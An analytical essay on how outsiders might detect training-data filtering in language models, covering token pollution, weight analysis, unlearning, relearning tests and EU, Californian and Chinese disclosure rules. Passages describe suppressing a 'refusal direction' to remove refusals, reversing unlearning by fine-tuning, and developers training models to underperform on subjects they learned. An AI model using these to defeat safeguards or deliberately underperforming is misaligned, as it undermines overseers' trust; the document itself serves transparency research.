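The best-known case of suspicious tokens involves phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label the more than 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain at least three Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 of them (46.6%) to be polluted, meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless. Of these, 459 were about gambling and 219 were sexual.

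The researchers then fine-tuned a model to label other vocabularies. It found 48 polluted tokens in recent Qwen models (1% of their long Chinese tokens) and 17 in DeepSeek-V3. It found none in GPT-4, which they suggest may indicate clean training data, but GPT-4 has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's vocabulary includes GPT-4's, and the percentages for Llama 3 imply that it has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4 has no more than that.

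GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and it could repeat 96.0% of the normal tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which splits these phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them. GPT-4o may do worse on polluted tokens because OpenAI built its tokenizer from uncleaned text but filtered out the spam before training the model.

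Zhang, Wang and colleagues think it more likely that GPT-4o saw the phrases in pretraining but not in later stages. As evidence, they cite a Chinese news page in mC4, a multilingual version of C4, that contains one gambling phrase 67 times. This example shows how spam gets into otherwise normal pages, but it doesn't show what OpenAI trained on.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that GPT-5 trained on phrases from adult websites, because it could translate some of these tokens, though not others. The phrases that OpenAI's models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, where people also publish lists of phrases to block. A model could therefore have learned a pornographic phrase from a blocklist, even if its developer had removed the pornography. The post selected candidate tokens by the length of their vectors, and a commenter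 objected that many other factors affect this length.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam the data contained. Common strings tend to enter the vocabulary early and get low IDs. The researchers built tokenizers from public corpora, measured how a token's frequency falls as its ID rises, and used that curve to convert IDs into frequencies. On mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%. The breakdown into gambling, pornography and other categories was less accurate.

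For GPT-4o, they used the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946. They estimated from the curve that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then divided this by the name's share of the text on pages that mention her, which gave an estimate that such pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. As a check, they added such pages to the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and built a new tokenizer, in which the name became token 181,497.

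The close match is less convincing than it looks. The estimate refers to Chinese text, but the Pile is mostly English, so 0.5% of the Pile is a different quantity. In the paper's estimates, the name is also about 2.6 times as frequent as a polite Chinese word for "hello", although the two tokens have similar IDs and should be about equally common by the paper's own method. Nearly all of this difference probably arises because the formula weights tokens by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

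The researchers acknowledge that they can't verify any of this without OpenAI's data. Their estimate describes the text used to train the tokenizer. If OpenAI removed spam after that, the model trained on less spam than they estimate, and the same evidence would suggest that OpenAI filtered its data rather than that it didn't.

### Directions in the output weights

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) looks for traces of training data without running the model. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token, and the model uses these rows to compute how likely each token is to come next. Miyashita applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which the rows vary, and listed the 20 top-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. Each direction's cluster score is the average similarity between the rows of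 its 20 tokens.

The lists differed greatly between the three models. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the directions separated kinds of words such as punctuation, category names and software terms. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the tightest cluster, with a score of 0.88, consisted of English words spelled with the long s, a letter in old books that resembles "f". In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tightest clusters consisted of Korean characters, and several looser ones contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. Miyashita found no such words in the other two models and concludes that they must have been common in Qwen's pretraining data.

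These results don't establish that Google and OpenAI filtered out this vocabulary and Alibaba did not. The lists cover at most 600 of Qwen's 151,936 tokens, and the three models differ in size, languages and tokenizer. Offensive words could also be common in Gemma's data without dominating any of its 30 strongest directions. Miyashita has no training data to check against and doesn't say whether Alibaba kept the words deliberately, overlooked them or didn't consider them offensive.

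A tight cluster may even indicate that its words were rare. Land and Bartolo found that the output weights of under-trained tokens point in a similar direction because training pushes them all the same way. The under-trained tokens they reported for earlier Gemma models included many with the old-fashioned "s", and those for earlier Qwen models included Korean characters that never occur in normal text. Gemma's old spellings might therefore stand out because the model saw them too rarely, whereas Miyashita infers that Google used a large collection of historical books.

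Miyashita proposes a separate score for how large a part each token plays in the main directions, and treats a low score as a sign that the token was rare in training. The score flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b (4.88% of the vocabulary), including a dense group of Chinese gambling phrases. This fits the idea that spam in the text used to build the tokenizer was scarce in the model's training data. The score also flags a Chinese token that users had already reported as faulty. Miyashita leaves a systematic test against labelled lists of faulty tokens for later work, and acknowledges that some low-scoring tokens may be rare words rather than faulty tokens.

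The comparison between base models and assistants is more useful to an outsider. Gemma's clusters were almost identical in both versions, so a tester with only the assistant would have reached the same result. Post-training rearranged many of Qwen's clusters, but the offensive ones were present before and after. OpenAI hasn't released a base version of gpt-oss, so a tester can't tell how far post-training changed its clusters.

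## Telling filtering apart from other causes of the same behaviour

All of these methods look for signs that a model learned unusually little about something. A filter can produce these signs, but the text may have been missing for another reason, or the developer may have changed the model after it learned from the text. These causes are hard to tell apart because the tester sees only the finished model.

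### When no test can separate two histories

Suppose one developer crawls a million pages and removes a thousand about nerve agents. Another developer's crawler never reaches those thousand pages. Both then train on the same 999,000. If $T$ is the training procedure, $D$ the final dataset and $s$ the random seed, each model is

$$M=T(D,s)$$

The two models have identical weights if they are trained with the same procedure and seed. A behavioural test examines only $M$, so it gives the same result for both, however sensitive it is. The tester needs evidence from outside the model, such as a copy of the crawl.

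Most rival explanations lead to models that are similar but not identical. A test result $E$ then favours filtering, $F$, over a rival, $R$, only if filtering makes that result more likely:

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

In this invented example, a tester starts with three equally likely explanations. The tester first finds that the model gives slurs low probabilities, then that it does so even in well-edited text, such as court rulings and novels.

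| Explanation | Chance of first result | Probability after it | Chance of second result | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list filter | 90% | 43% | 80% | 80% |
| Quality filter | 90% | 43% | 10% | 10% |
| More technical data | 30% | 14% | 30% | 10% |

The first result can't distinguish between the two filters, and testing more slurs in the same way wouldn't change that. The second result can, because a quality filter would usually keep a court ruling that quotes a slur, while a word list would remove it. The final 80% still depends on the assumption that one of the three explanations is true.

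### Text that was missing for other reasons

A crawler may never collect the relevant pages, because some newspapers block crawlers and many forums are visible only to members. Censorship can also remove text before a crawler reaches it. Chinese websites delete discussion of the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, so a model trained mostly on Chinese web pages would learn little about it even if its developer filtered nothing.

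To check whether a gap in the crawl explains the behaviour, a tester can count pages on the subject in Common Crawl snapshots from before the model's cutoff date. If there are plenty, and other models trained on Common Crawl predict them well, a gap is less likely. The tester can also compare languages. Censorship of Chinese websites wouldn't easily explain why a model with good English also assigns low probability to English accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

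Quality filters can reduce the amount of text on a sensitive subject without targeting it, as Li and colleagues' filter for CuraWeb did with adult content. If a model performed worse than expected on carefully edited sensitive text but normally on badly written text about harmless subjects, that would be evidence against a quality filter being the cause.

Deduplication removes repeated text whether or not it is harmful. If hundreds of sites post the same extremist manifesto, deduplication may leave one copy, and the model may then be unable to recite it. A tester could try harmless texts that circulate in about as many near-identical copies, such as software licences. If the model recites those, deduplication is a poor explanation for its failure to recite the manifesto.

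A developer can also dilute a subject by adding other text. If synthetic mathematics makes up half of the new training mix, every subject in the other half has half its former share. Dilution affects recipes and football gossip as much as slurs, so a shortfall limited to slurs would be evidence against it. Dilution should also have little effect on how a model continues a sentence that opens like a forum post, because mathematics problems rarely open that way.

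Synthetic training text is harder to rule out as a cause. According to the Qwen2 Technical Report, Alibaba used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data. A model trained on text written by an assistant that avoids slurs may learn to prefer milder words even if nobody removed anything from the data. This explanation is less likely if the shortfall is just as large in kinds of text that assistants seldom write, such as long forum arguments.

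### Base models that refuse

Some developers include instructions with worked answers in pretraining, so a base model may already behave like an assistant. Researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", which probably missed some refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their assistant versions.

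The researchers then compared the models' internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". Suppressing this direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, as it does in assistants, but it didn't work on the LLaMA 1 base model. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that Qwen and Gemma already had.

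Commenters on these results suggested different causes for the two newer models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Alibaba added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to Qwen2's pretraining, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If that filter removed answers that complied with harmful requests, most of the remaining answers to such requests would be refusals. Both models also came after ChatGPT, whose refusals people had copied onto the web.

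None of this explains why LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests, since its training data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were often short and blunt. When the researchers added the base model's own refusal direction to its activations, it often said it didn't understand or couldn't help. Pythia-12B, trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant, and all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite. A base model continues the text it is given, and a polite assistant in a text would probably refuse to help with a crime.

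A tester checking for filtering should avoid the conversational format and measure the probabilities of sensitive words in other text, such as the middle of a news report or a textbook chapter. If those words are still improbable where nobody is asking for help, assistant-style data is a weaker explanation.

### Post-training that the developer does not disclose

A developer may also release a "base" model that has already had some safety training, or release only an assistant. An earlier checkpoint would help to rule out post-training as the cause of a gap, because post-training can't have caused a gap that was already there during pretraining. Few developers publish such checkpoints.

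For the experiment on political topics in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, researchers trained one version of a model to imitate another, then measured how much the two versions' activations still differed on 518 groups of ten prompts. For Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics showed the largest difference. For a DeepSeek model, neither of the two relevant groups was among the top ten, and the overall ranking was only about one standard deviation better than a random order. In the Llama 2 control, the Chinese group scored below the average for harmless prompts.

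It is unclear whether the Qwen2.5 result concerns a base model. One appendix lists the tested model as a base model and another as the assistant, and the described procedure fits the assistant better. In either case, the comparison can't trace the cause to pretraining, because both versions come from the same pretraining run. A filter applied then would affect both, so most of its effect would cancel out. A large difference therefore points to a later stage, but a small one is little evidence against a pretraining filter. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training and say that their comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

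A single word can also make an assistant refuse a prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight assistants from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each of 130 prompts that all eight had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

They then scored 71,583 words by how far each one shifted Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. Harm filters target many of the same words, and sexual words also produced the most flinching in Morgin.ai's study. A tester with access only to the assistant model could easily mistake this aversion for a gap in the training data.

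Pretraining may account for part of the aversion, given how often base models refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, and they state that none of their results shows that safety training is the cause. They also measured how a model responds after reading a word, which may differ from how readily it writes one. Repeating the experiment on the base and assistant versions of the same model would help to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, and measuring each word's probability in both versions would test how readily they write it.

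When Zhang and colleagues added words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to 96 harmful prompts, refusals fell by about 19 percentage points compared with neutral words. On 96 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, they fell by 30 points. Testers can easily try the same change. If a model refuses a question but answers it correctly and in detail when the prompt asks for a whimsical style, it already had the knowledge, so a filter can't have removed all the relevant text.

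### Knowledge that the developer deleted

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after a model has learned it, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted subject move towards a random direction, while its activations on other subjects stay roughly the same. The model then answers questions on the unwanted subject badly, although much of the knowledge may still be in its weights.

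Another approach prepares for deletion during pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method developed by AE Studio with researchers at Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules, which the developer can delete after training.

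The resulting model behaves much like one trained on filtered data. For each model, Roland and colleagues measured what share of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict a subject equally well. In a test on children's stories, where stories about deadlines were one excluded topic, the share for that topic was 65% with filtering and 61% with GRAM. For a topic that both models kept, it was 99%. They also tested GRAM on virology, hacking, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and its results stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

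A developer could thus train on thousands of virology papers and still release a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. With the modules removed, the remaining network would probably look like any other, so its structure might not reveal the method. GRAM is currently an unlikely explanation for a gap in a commercial model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used it in any production model and may never do so.

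Membership tests might still help to tell GRAM from filtering, although nobody appears to have tried them for this. In the experiment with real subject areas, sensitive text updated the shared weights about half the time, so the tests might find faint traces of individual virology papers that a filter would have kept out entirely.

The other observation is whether the model knows a sensitive subject mainly from pages that a classifier would probably have missed. If it does, filtering is a better explanation than GRAM. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the figure for excluded subjects was 85% with filtering but 60% with GRAM. They think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

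### How quickly knowledge returns

One way to tell unlearning from filtering is to fine-tune the model on the missing knowledge and measure how quickly it learns. If unlearning left the knowledge in the weights, a little training should bring it back, whereas a model that never had it has to learn it from the beginning. The tester needs the weights, or at least a service that allows fine-tuning.

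*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers removed biology in four ways, then retrained each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did. One method, SGTM, which resembles GRAM, confines most biology knowledge to certain weights and then sets those weights to zero.

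| How the model lost its biology knowledge | Tokens needed to regain it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Training on everything, then deleting the biology weights (SGTM) | 92 million |

The filtered models needed about seven times as much text as the unlearned one. This fits the slow recovery of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues also found that about half a million tokens of retraining mostly reversed unlearning but had much less effect on filtered models and on GRAM.

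The table also shows that relearning speed can't distinguish filtering from SGTM. The SGTM model had trained on the biology articles, but it took exactly as long to recover as the model with the broader filter. Relearning speed is also a poor guide to how much a filter removed. The number of tokens needed to recover differed by only 7 million between the two filters, although one removed three more subjects than the other.

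### When relearning speed misleads

No fixed number of retraining tokens separates suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then retrained them on medical papers. Their largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens to match an unfiltered one, about a nine-hundredth of what the broader filter required in the biology experiment, though the two experiments used different models, texts and targets. For a baseline, a tester would need to run the same retraining on a comparable subject that the model certainly never saw, such as a set of invented facts.

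Glarou and Jaggi also trained models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text, which made that text less probable. These are the tokens, in millions, that each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
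|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model took about 20 times as long to recover as the model that had never trained on the text. A tester who relied on relearning speed would correctly conclude that the developer had filtered medical text, but might badly overestimate how much. Nobody appears to have measured whether suppression without a filter would slow relearning as much. If it did, the tester could wrongly infer a filter.

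Suppression of this kind may be easier to recognise before any retraining. A model trained without medical data can still make reasonable guesses from general knowledge, whereas a suppressed model may give the right answers even lower probabilities. In the largest models, filtering alone raised the loss on correct medical answers by 1.27, while suppression raised it by 4.09 and RMU by 4.69. If a model scores much worse than missing data would explain, that is evidence against filtering as the only cause. However, outsiders have no filtered version of the same model for comparison, so it is hard for them to estimate how much worse missing data alone would make it.

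Ordinary fine-tuning can also slow relearning if it lasts long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small models an artificial language with four levels of rules, then continued training on text that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the excluded rules but kept internal representations of them for far longer.

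The researchers then reintroduced the full language after different amounts of fine-tuning. After short fine-tuning, the model recovered the excluded rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them. After the longest fine-tuning, this was true only at the top level. The model always recovered rules at the lowest level more slowly than a new model learned them, because it first had to undo the suppression. These results come from a single run on a toy language, but they suggest that heavy post-training could make a model look as if it had never seen material that was in its training data.

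The choice of retraining text matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that had unlearned facts from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. In one case, retraining on text about the same topic restored nothing, even after many steps, while text on a different topic with similar sentence structure brought the forgotten words back after a few updates. A tester who used only same-topic text would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was absent.

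Unlearned models also differ in how quickly they recover forgotten knowledge. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), models tended to need fewer steps when the knowledge was still more accessible internally (correlation −0.70). This measure of accessibility could not certify that any particular fact was gone, so a tester could not use it to determine whether a developer had removed a given document.

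A better design is to retrain on some facts and test others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on some of the facts it had unlearned and tested it on the rest, which nobody could guess from the first set. Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Since the retraining text didn't contain the tested facts, the model must still have stored them. A similar result with facts about a supposedly filtered subject would be strong evidence that the model had trained on them.

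If the other facts don't return, filtering is only one of the remaining explanations. The developer may instead have deleted the weights that held them, or trained a new model to imitate one that had unlearned them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests the second method and finds that imitation makes unlearning harder to reverse. In one experiment, a new model with random initial weights learned to copy the predictions of a model that had unlearned Korean. Half of its training text was Korean, so a missing ability in a model like this would not mean that anyone had filtered the text.

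## How far these inferences can serve transparency

Nobody can yet work out a whole filtering policy from a model's behaviour, but an outsider may only want to discover a filter the developer never mentioned, check a statement the developer made, or find out whether filtering changed between two versions of a model. A test that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another, mostly because the tester starts with different information in each case.

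### Discovering an unknown filter

Suppose a test flags 70% of the models whose developers filtered a category and 30% of the models whose developers didn't. If the tester initially thought the two equally likely, the probability of filtering after a flag is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.3}=0.70$$

Nearly a third of such accusations would be wrong. The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability:

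| Probability of filtering before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 95% | 79% |

Someone looking for an unknown filter will usually start with a prior nearer to 10% than to 50%, because they have no reason to suspect the category. A second test with the same error rates would raise a probability of 70% to 84%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, which they often won't be. For example, a quality filter that removed forum pages could make both a membership test and a word-probability test flag slurs.

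Testing many categories adds to the problem. If the tester examines 40 categories that the developer left alone, each at the 5% level, the tester will get two false flags on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. Suppose the developer filtered two other categories, and the test detects each with 80% probability. The tester should then expect 1.6 correct flags and two false ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

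A stricter threshold of 0.125% per category would keep the chance of any false alarm among the 40 below 5%. By the sample-size formula for dataset inference, this roughly doubles the number of documents needed, from about 6,300 per group to 13,200 for a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Testers could often handle that many documents, but the stricter threshold only protects against chance, not against other causes of a gap, such as a shortage of forum pages. An open-ended search is therefore best used to choose categories to test separately on new texts or to ask the developer about.

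### Checking a developer's statement

When a developer says it filtered a category, the tester can run one test instead of 40 and starts with a higher probability that the filter exists. A description of the filtering method also helps the tester choose texts, and one strong observation can refute a specific claim.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2025) describes a check of this kind. OpenAI had reported excellent results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said the problems had not been in the training data. GPT-4 later turned out to solve all of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The sample was small, and the newer problems may have been harder, but the contrast was large enough to need an explanation. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such tests to check the figures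 developers publish, not to replace them.

How much a check can achieve depends on how specific the statement is:

| Invented statement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| "We filter harmful content." | Almost nothing |
| "We removed every page from these 500 websites." | The model recognises random strings planted only on those sites |
| "We removed pages with two or more of these terms." | Membership scores don't fall between pages with one term and similar pages with two |
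| "The filter lowered the score on this public test by 10 points." | Outsiders run both versions and get a different result |

A negative result doesn't prove that a developer lied. One of the filters in Anthropic's experiments left the model slightly better at weapons questions, so a truthful claim to have used it would have looked false. The table of probabilities also shows that a weak test should lower confidence in a plausible claim only a little. A tester who is 90% sure that the developer used a filter should still be 79% sure after the test finds nothing. To check a claim properly, the tester needs to know how often the test detects a filter of the stated strength, and the developer is usually the only one who can measure that.

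### Tracking change between versions

Successive versions of a model often share a tokenizer, a crawler and much of the pipeline, so comparing them avoids some of the differences that make another developer's model a poor reference. Suppose a tester measures the corrected probability gap for 40 categories of words, using the older version as the reference. If the gap is within 0.2 nats of zero for 39 categories but is 0.9 nats for slurs, something that particularly affects slurs has probably changed.

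A difference between two models need not come from a filter, because developers change many things at once. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. An outsider who compared the two models couldn't tell which of these had caused a difference. General progress can also hide the effect of removing data, as it did when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far higher than Kimi K3 on hacking despite the removal of security material.

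Monitoring successive versions of a model for signs of filtering works best when the developer releases a base model each time. The tester should choose the test sentences and the analysis before a new version appears, and keep the results for old versions, because companies withdraw models from their services. An unexpected drop in the results between versions is a good reason to ask the developer what changed. Comparing versions can't reveal a filter that the developer has used unchanged since the first one.

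### Misleading a tester without lying

A developer can make these tests much weaker by releasing only an assistant model or by withholding token probabilities. It can do either without saying anything false, and can have ordinary commercial reasons for doing so.

Late-stage data can disguise a filter more selectively. Suppose a developer removes all detailed virology from pretraining, then adds a few thousand harmless encyclopedia articles about viruses in mid-training. The model learns the vocabulary from these articles, so the probabilities it assigns to words like "filovirus" recover, but the articles contain none of the removed laboratory methods. A tester who looked only at those words would probably miss the filter. Multiple-choice practice would also raise scores on the usual tests of dangerous knowledge without restoring much of that knowledge.

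Post-training can create errors in either direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data, which would defeat tests that ask it to recite. Documents the developer kept would then look as if a filter had removed them. A developer who wanted credit for careful filtering could instead train the model to do badly on a subject it had learned.

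Developers can easily prepare a model for a published test. They may even do so unintentionally, if a crawler collects the test's list of charged words and sentences from GitHub and the model trains on it. A tester can guard against this by publishing the method but keeping some test sentences private. Others then have to trust the tester about those sentences, unless a second group has its own private set.

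A developer can also rely on vague wording, such as mentioning a filter without saying how much it removed. Readers will tend to assume the filter was effective, and a behavioural test that finds a small gap will seem to confirm that assumption.

### When publishing results helps attackers

Publishing test results about a model's dangerous knowledge can help someone who plans to misuse it. If a tester reports that an open-weight model knows almost nothing about how viruses spread but a great deal about how to grow them, such a person learns what to ask the model and what they still have to find elsewhere. A list of the documents that the filter removed would be worse, because they could train the model further on those texts. O'Brien and colleagues restored some of their models' knowledge by training them on papers about exactly the filtered subjects.

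O'Brien and colleagues explain that they could be fairly open about their data and results because the knowledge they tested was only a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Someone who tests a commercial model for dangerous knowledge can't be as open. The usual practice in computer security is to tell the company about a flaw privately and wait until it has fixed it. This can work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it works badly for open-weight models because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

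For weapons subjects, a tester could publish a single score for the whole category and the test's error rates, and give the details only to the developer and a government institute. Most other subjects don't need this caution. If a word list removed sex education or text about transgender people, publishing examples would help the people affected without helping attackers.

### The EU's public summary

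Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template's section on illegal content requires a "general description" of the measures, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers, taken to avoid or remove such content. It does not require details that would reveal trade secrets.

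The section covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and pirated works. It excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A filter for published papers on dangerous viruses would seem to fall outside it, because such papers are generally legal. So would quality filters and a filter for legal pornography. A developer can therefore complete the section correctly without mentioning most of the filters a tester might look for.

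Other parts of the form could help more. Developers must list the largest public datasets they used and, if they used only part of one, describe their general approach to selecting it. They must also name the top 10% of the internet domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content. A tester could then rule out a block on any listed site. However, the form does not require the exact mix of sources, and developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the digital policy group Open Future, criticises the Commission for settling for these ranges instead of the precise figures the group had proposed.

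OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. Under illegal content, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. It does not give a threshold or the amount removed. It also mentions filtering for quality, safety and personal information, and using a US government list of piracy sites. It names Common Crawl as a source, but not which snapshots OpenAI used or how OpenAI selected pages from them. It describes the types of site crawled, such as patent repositories and government resources, but does not name the domains. The *gpt-oss* model card, which no law required in that form, was more useful to a tester because it named biosecurity.

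The summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission requires an update at least every six months if further training makes one necessary. Even so, someone looking for a change in filtering between two releases may find that both share the same summary.

### What developers had published by December 2026

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these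 rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

By early December, the *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, that appeared to need one but had none. The tracker grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Pleias, a small developer, received A+ for both, GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 received D+ for both. These grades are a poor guide to openness about filtering, because only 17 of the 242 points in Blankvoort and colleagues' grading scheme concern data processing.

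The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems that matter more to a tester. Microsoft, like OpenAI, wrote that it "may use" certain filters. xAI's summary for Grok listed no relevant measure in the section on illegal content. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and none listed the sites it crawled. Without the version, a tester can't check whether a page was ever available to the developer.

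The AI Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation on their data, including how they cleaned and filtered it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The documentation stays confidential, so the Office may learn more than the public, which benefits only if the Office acts on what it finds.

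### California, China and the transparency index

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the state's residents to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" and its purpose. A developer could apparently meet this last requirement by writing that it cleaned the data to improve quality and safety. Analyses by the California Assembly and Senate show that earlier drafts required developers to describe the cleaning and processing, not just say that it took place.

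Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises both Anthropic's response to the law and the law itself. The post argues that the law requires precise details about minor matters, such as the date a developer first used a dataset, but neglects dangerous material and the steps taken to filter it.

China goes furthest in regulating the filtering itself. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public should reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It should filter the rest with methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks. It must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

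The Chinese rules define unwanted content broadly, and include material that threatens state power or national unity. A tester examining a model built for Chinese users therefore starts with a good idea of which subjects its developer had to filter. But companies report their results to regulators, not to the public, and the rules set only a minimum, so the tester can't tell from them how much more a developer removed.

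Voluntary disclosure has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but all six companies for which the index lists a change scored lower than the year before. Three of the 100 indicators concern data processing, including its methods and purpose, so a company could score 97 without revealing anything about its filters.

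A company's overall score can also be a poor guide to whether it discloses a particular document. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the Dublin tracker found no EU summary for four of its recent Granite models.

### The case for secrecy

Companies keep quiet about pretraining because of real concerns about competition and copyright. Deciding which pages to keep is expensive and can noticeably improve a model, and a rival could copy a published recipe in weeks. A list of sources could also become evidence in court. The Commission accepts part of this argument, since it designed its form to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

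Security gives developers another reason to withhold details of their filtering. With the exact classifier and threshold, an attacker could reword dangerous text until it passed the filter, then post it where a crawler would find it. The classifier could also help someone find the most dangerous pages in a public crawl. For weapons subjects, these risks are a strong argument against full publication.

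None of these reasons does much to justify hiding the approximate share of documents that a harm filter removed. A company could disclose that its filter for weapons biology removed 3% of web documents without naming any copyrighted work or giving attackers any text, and rivals would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. Some companies may fear criticism, because any published figure will seem too high to some people and too low to others. That fear is understandable, but it is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting a trade secret.

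### More direct evidence

The simplest improvement would be for developers to publish each filter's category, its general method and the share of documents it removed at each training stage, which would give testers the precise claims they most lack. Developers already have this information or can get it from their records. For subjects that aren't dangerous, they could also release the classifier and threshold. Outsiders could then run the filter on Common Crawl to see what it removes, and use the model only to check that the developer had applied it.

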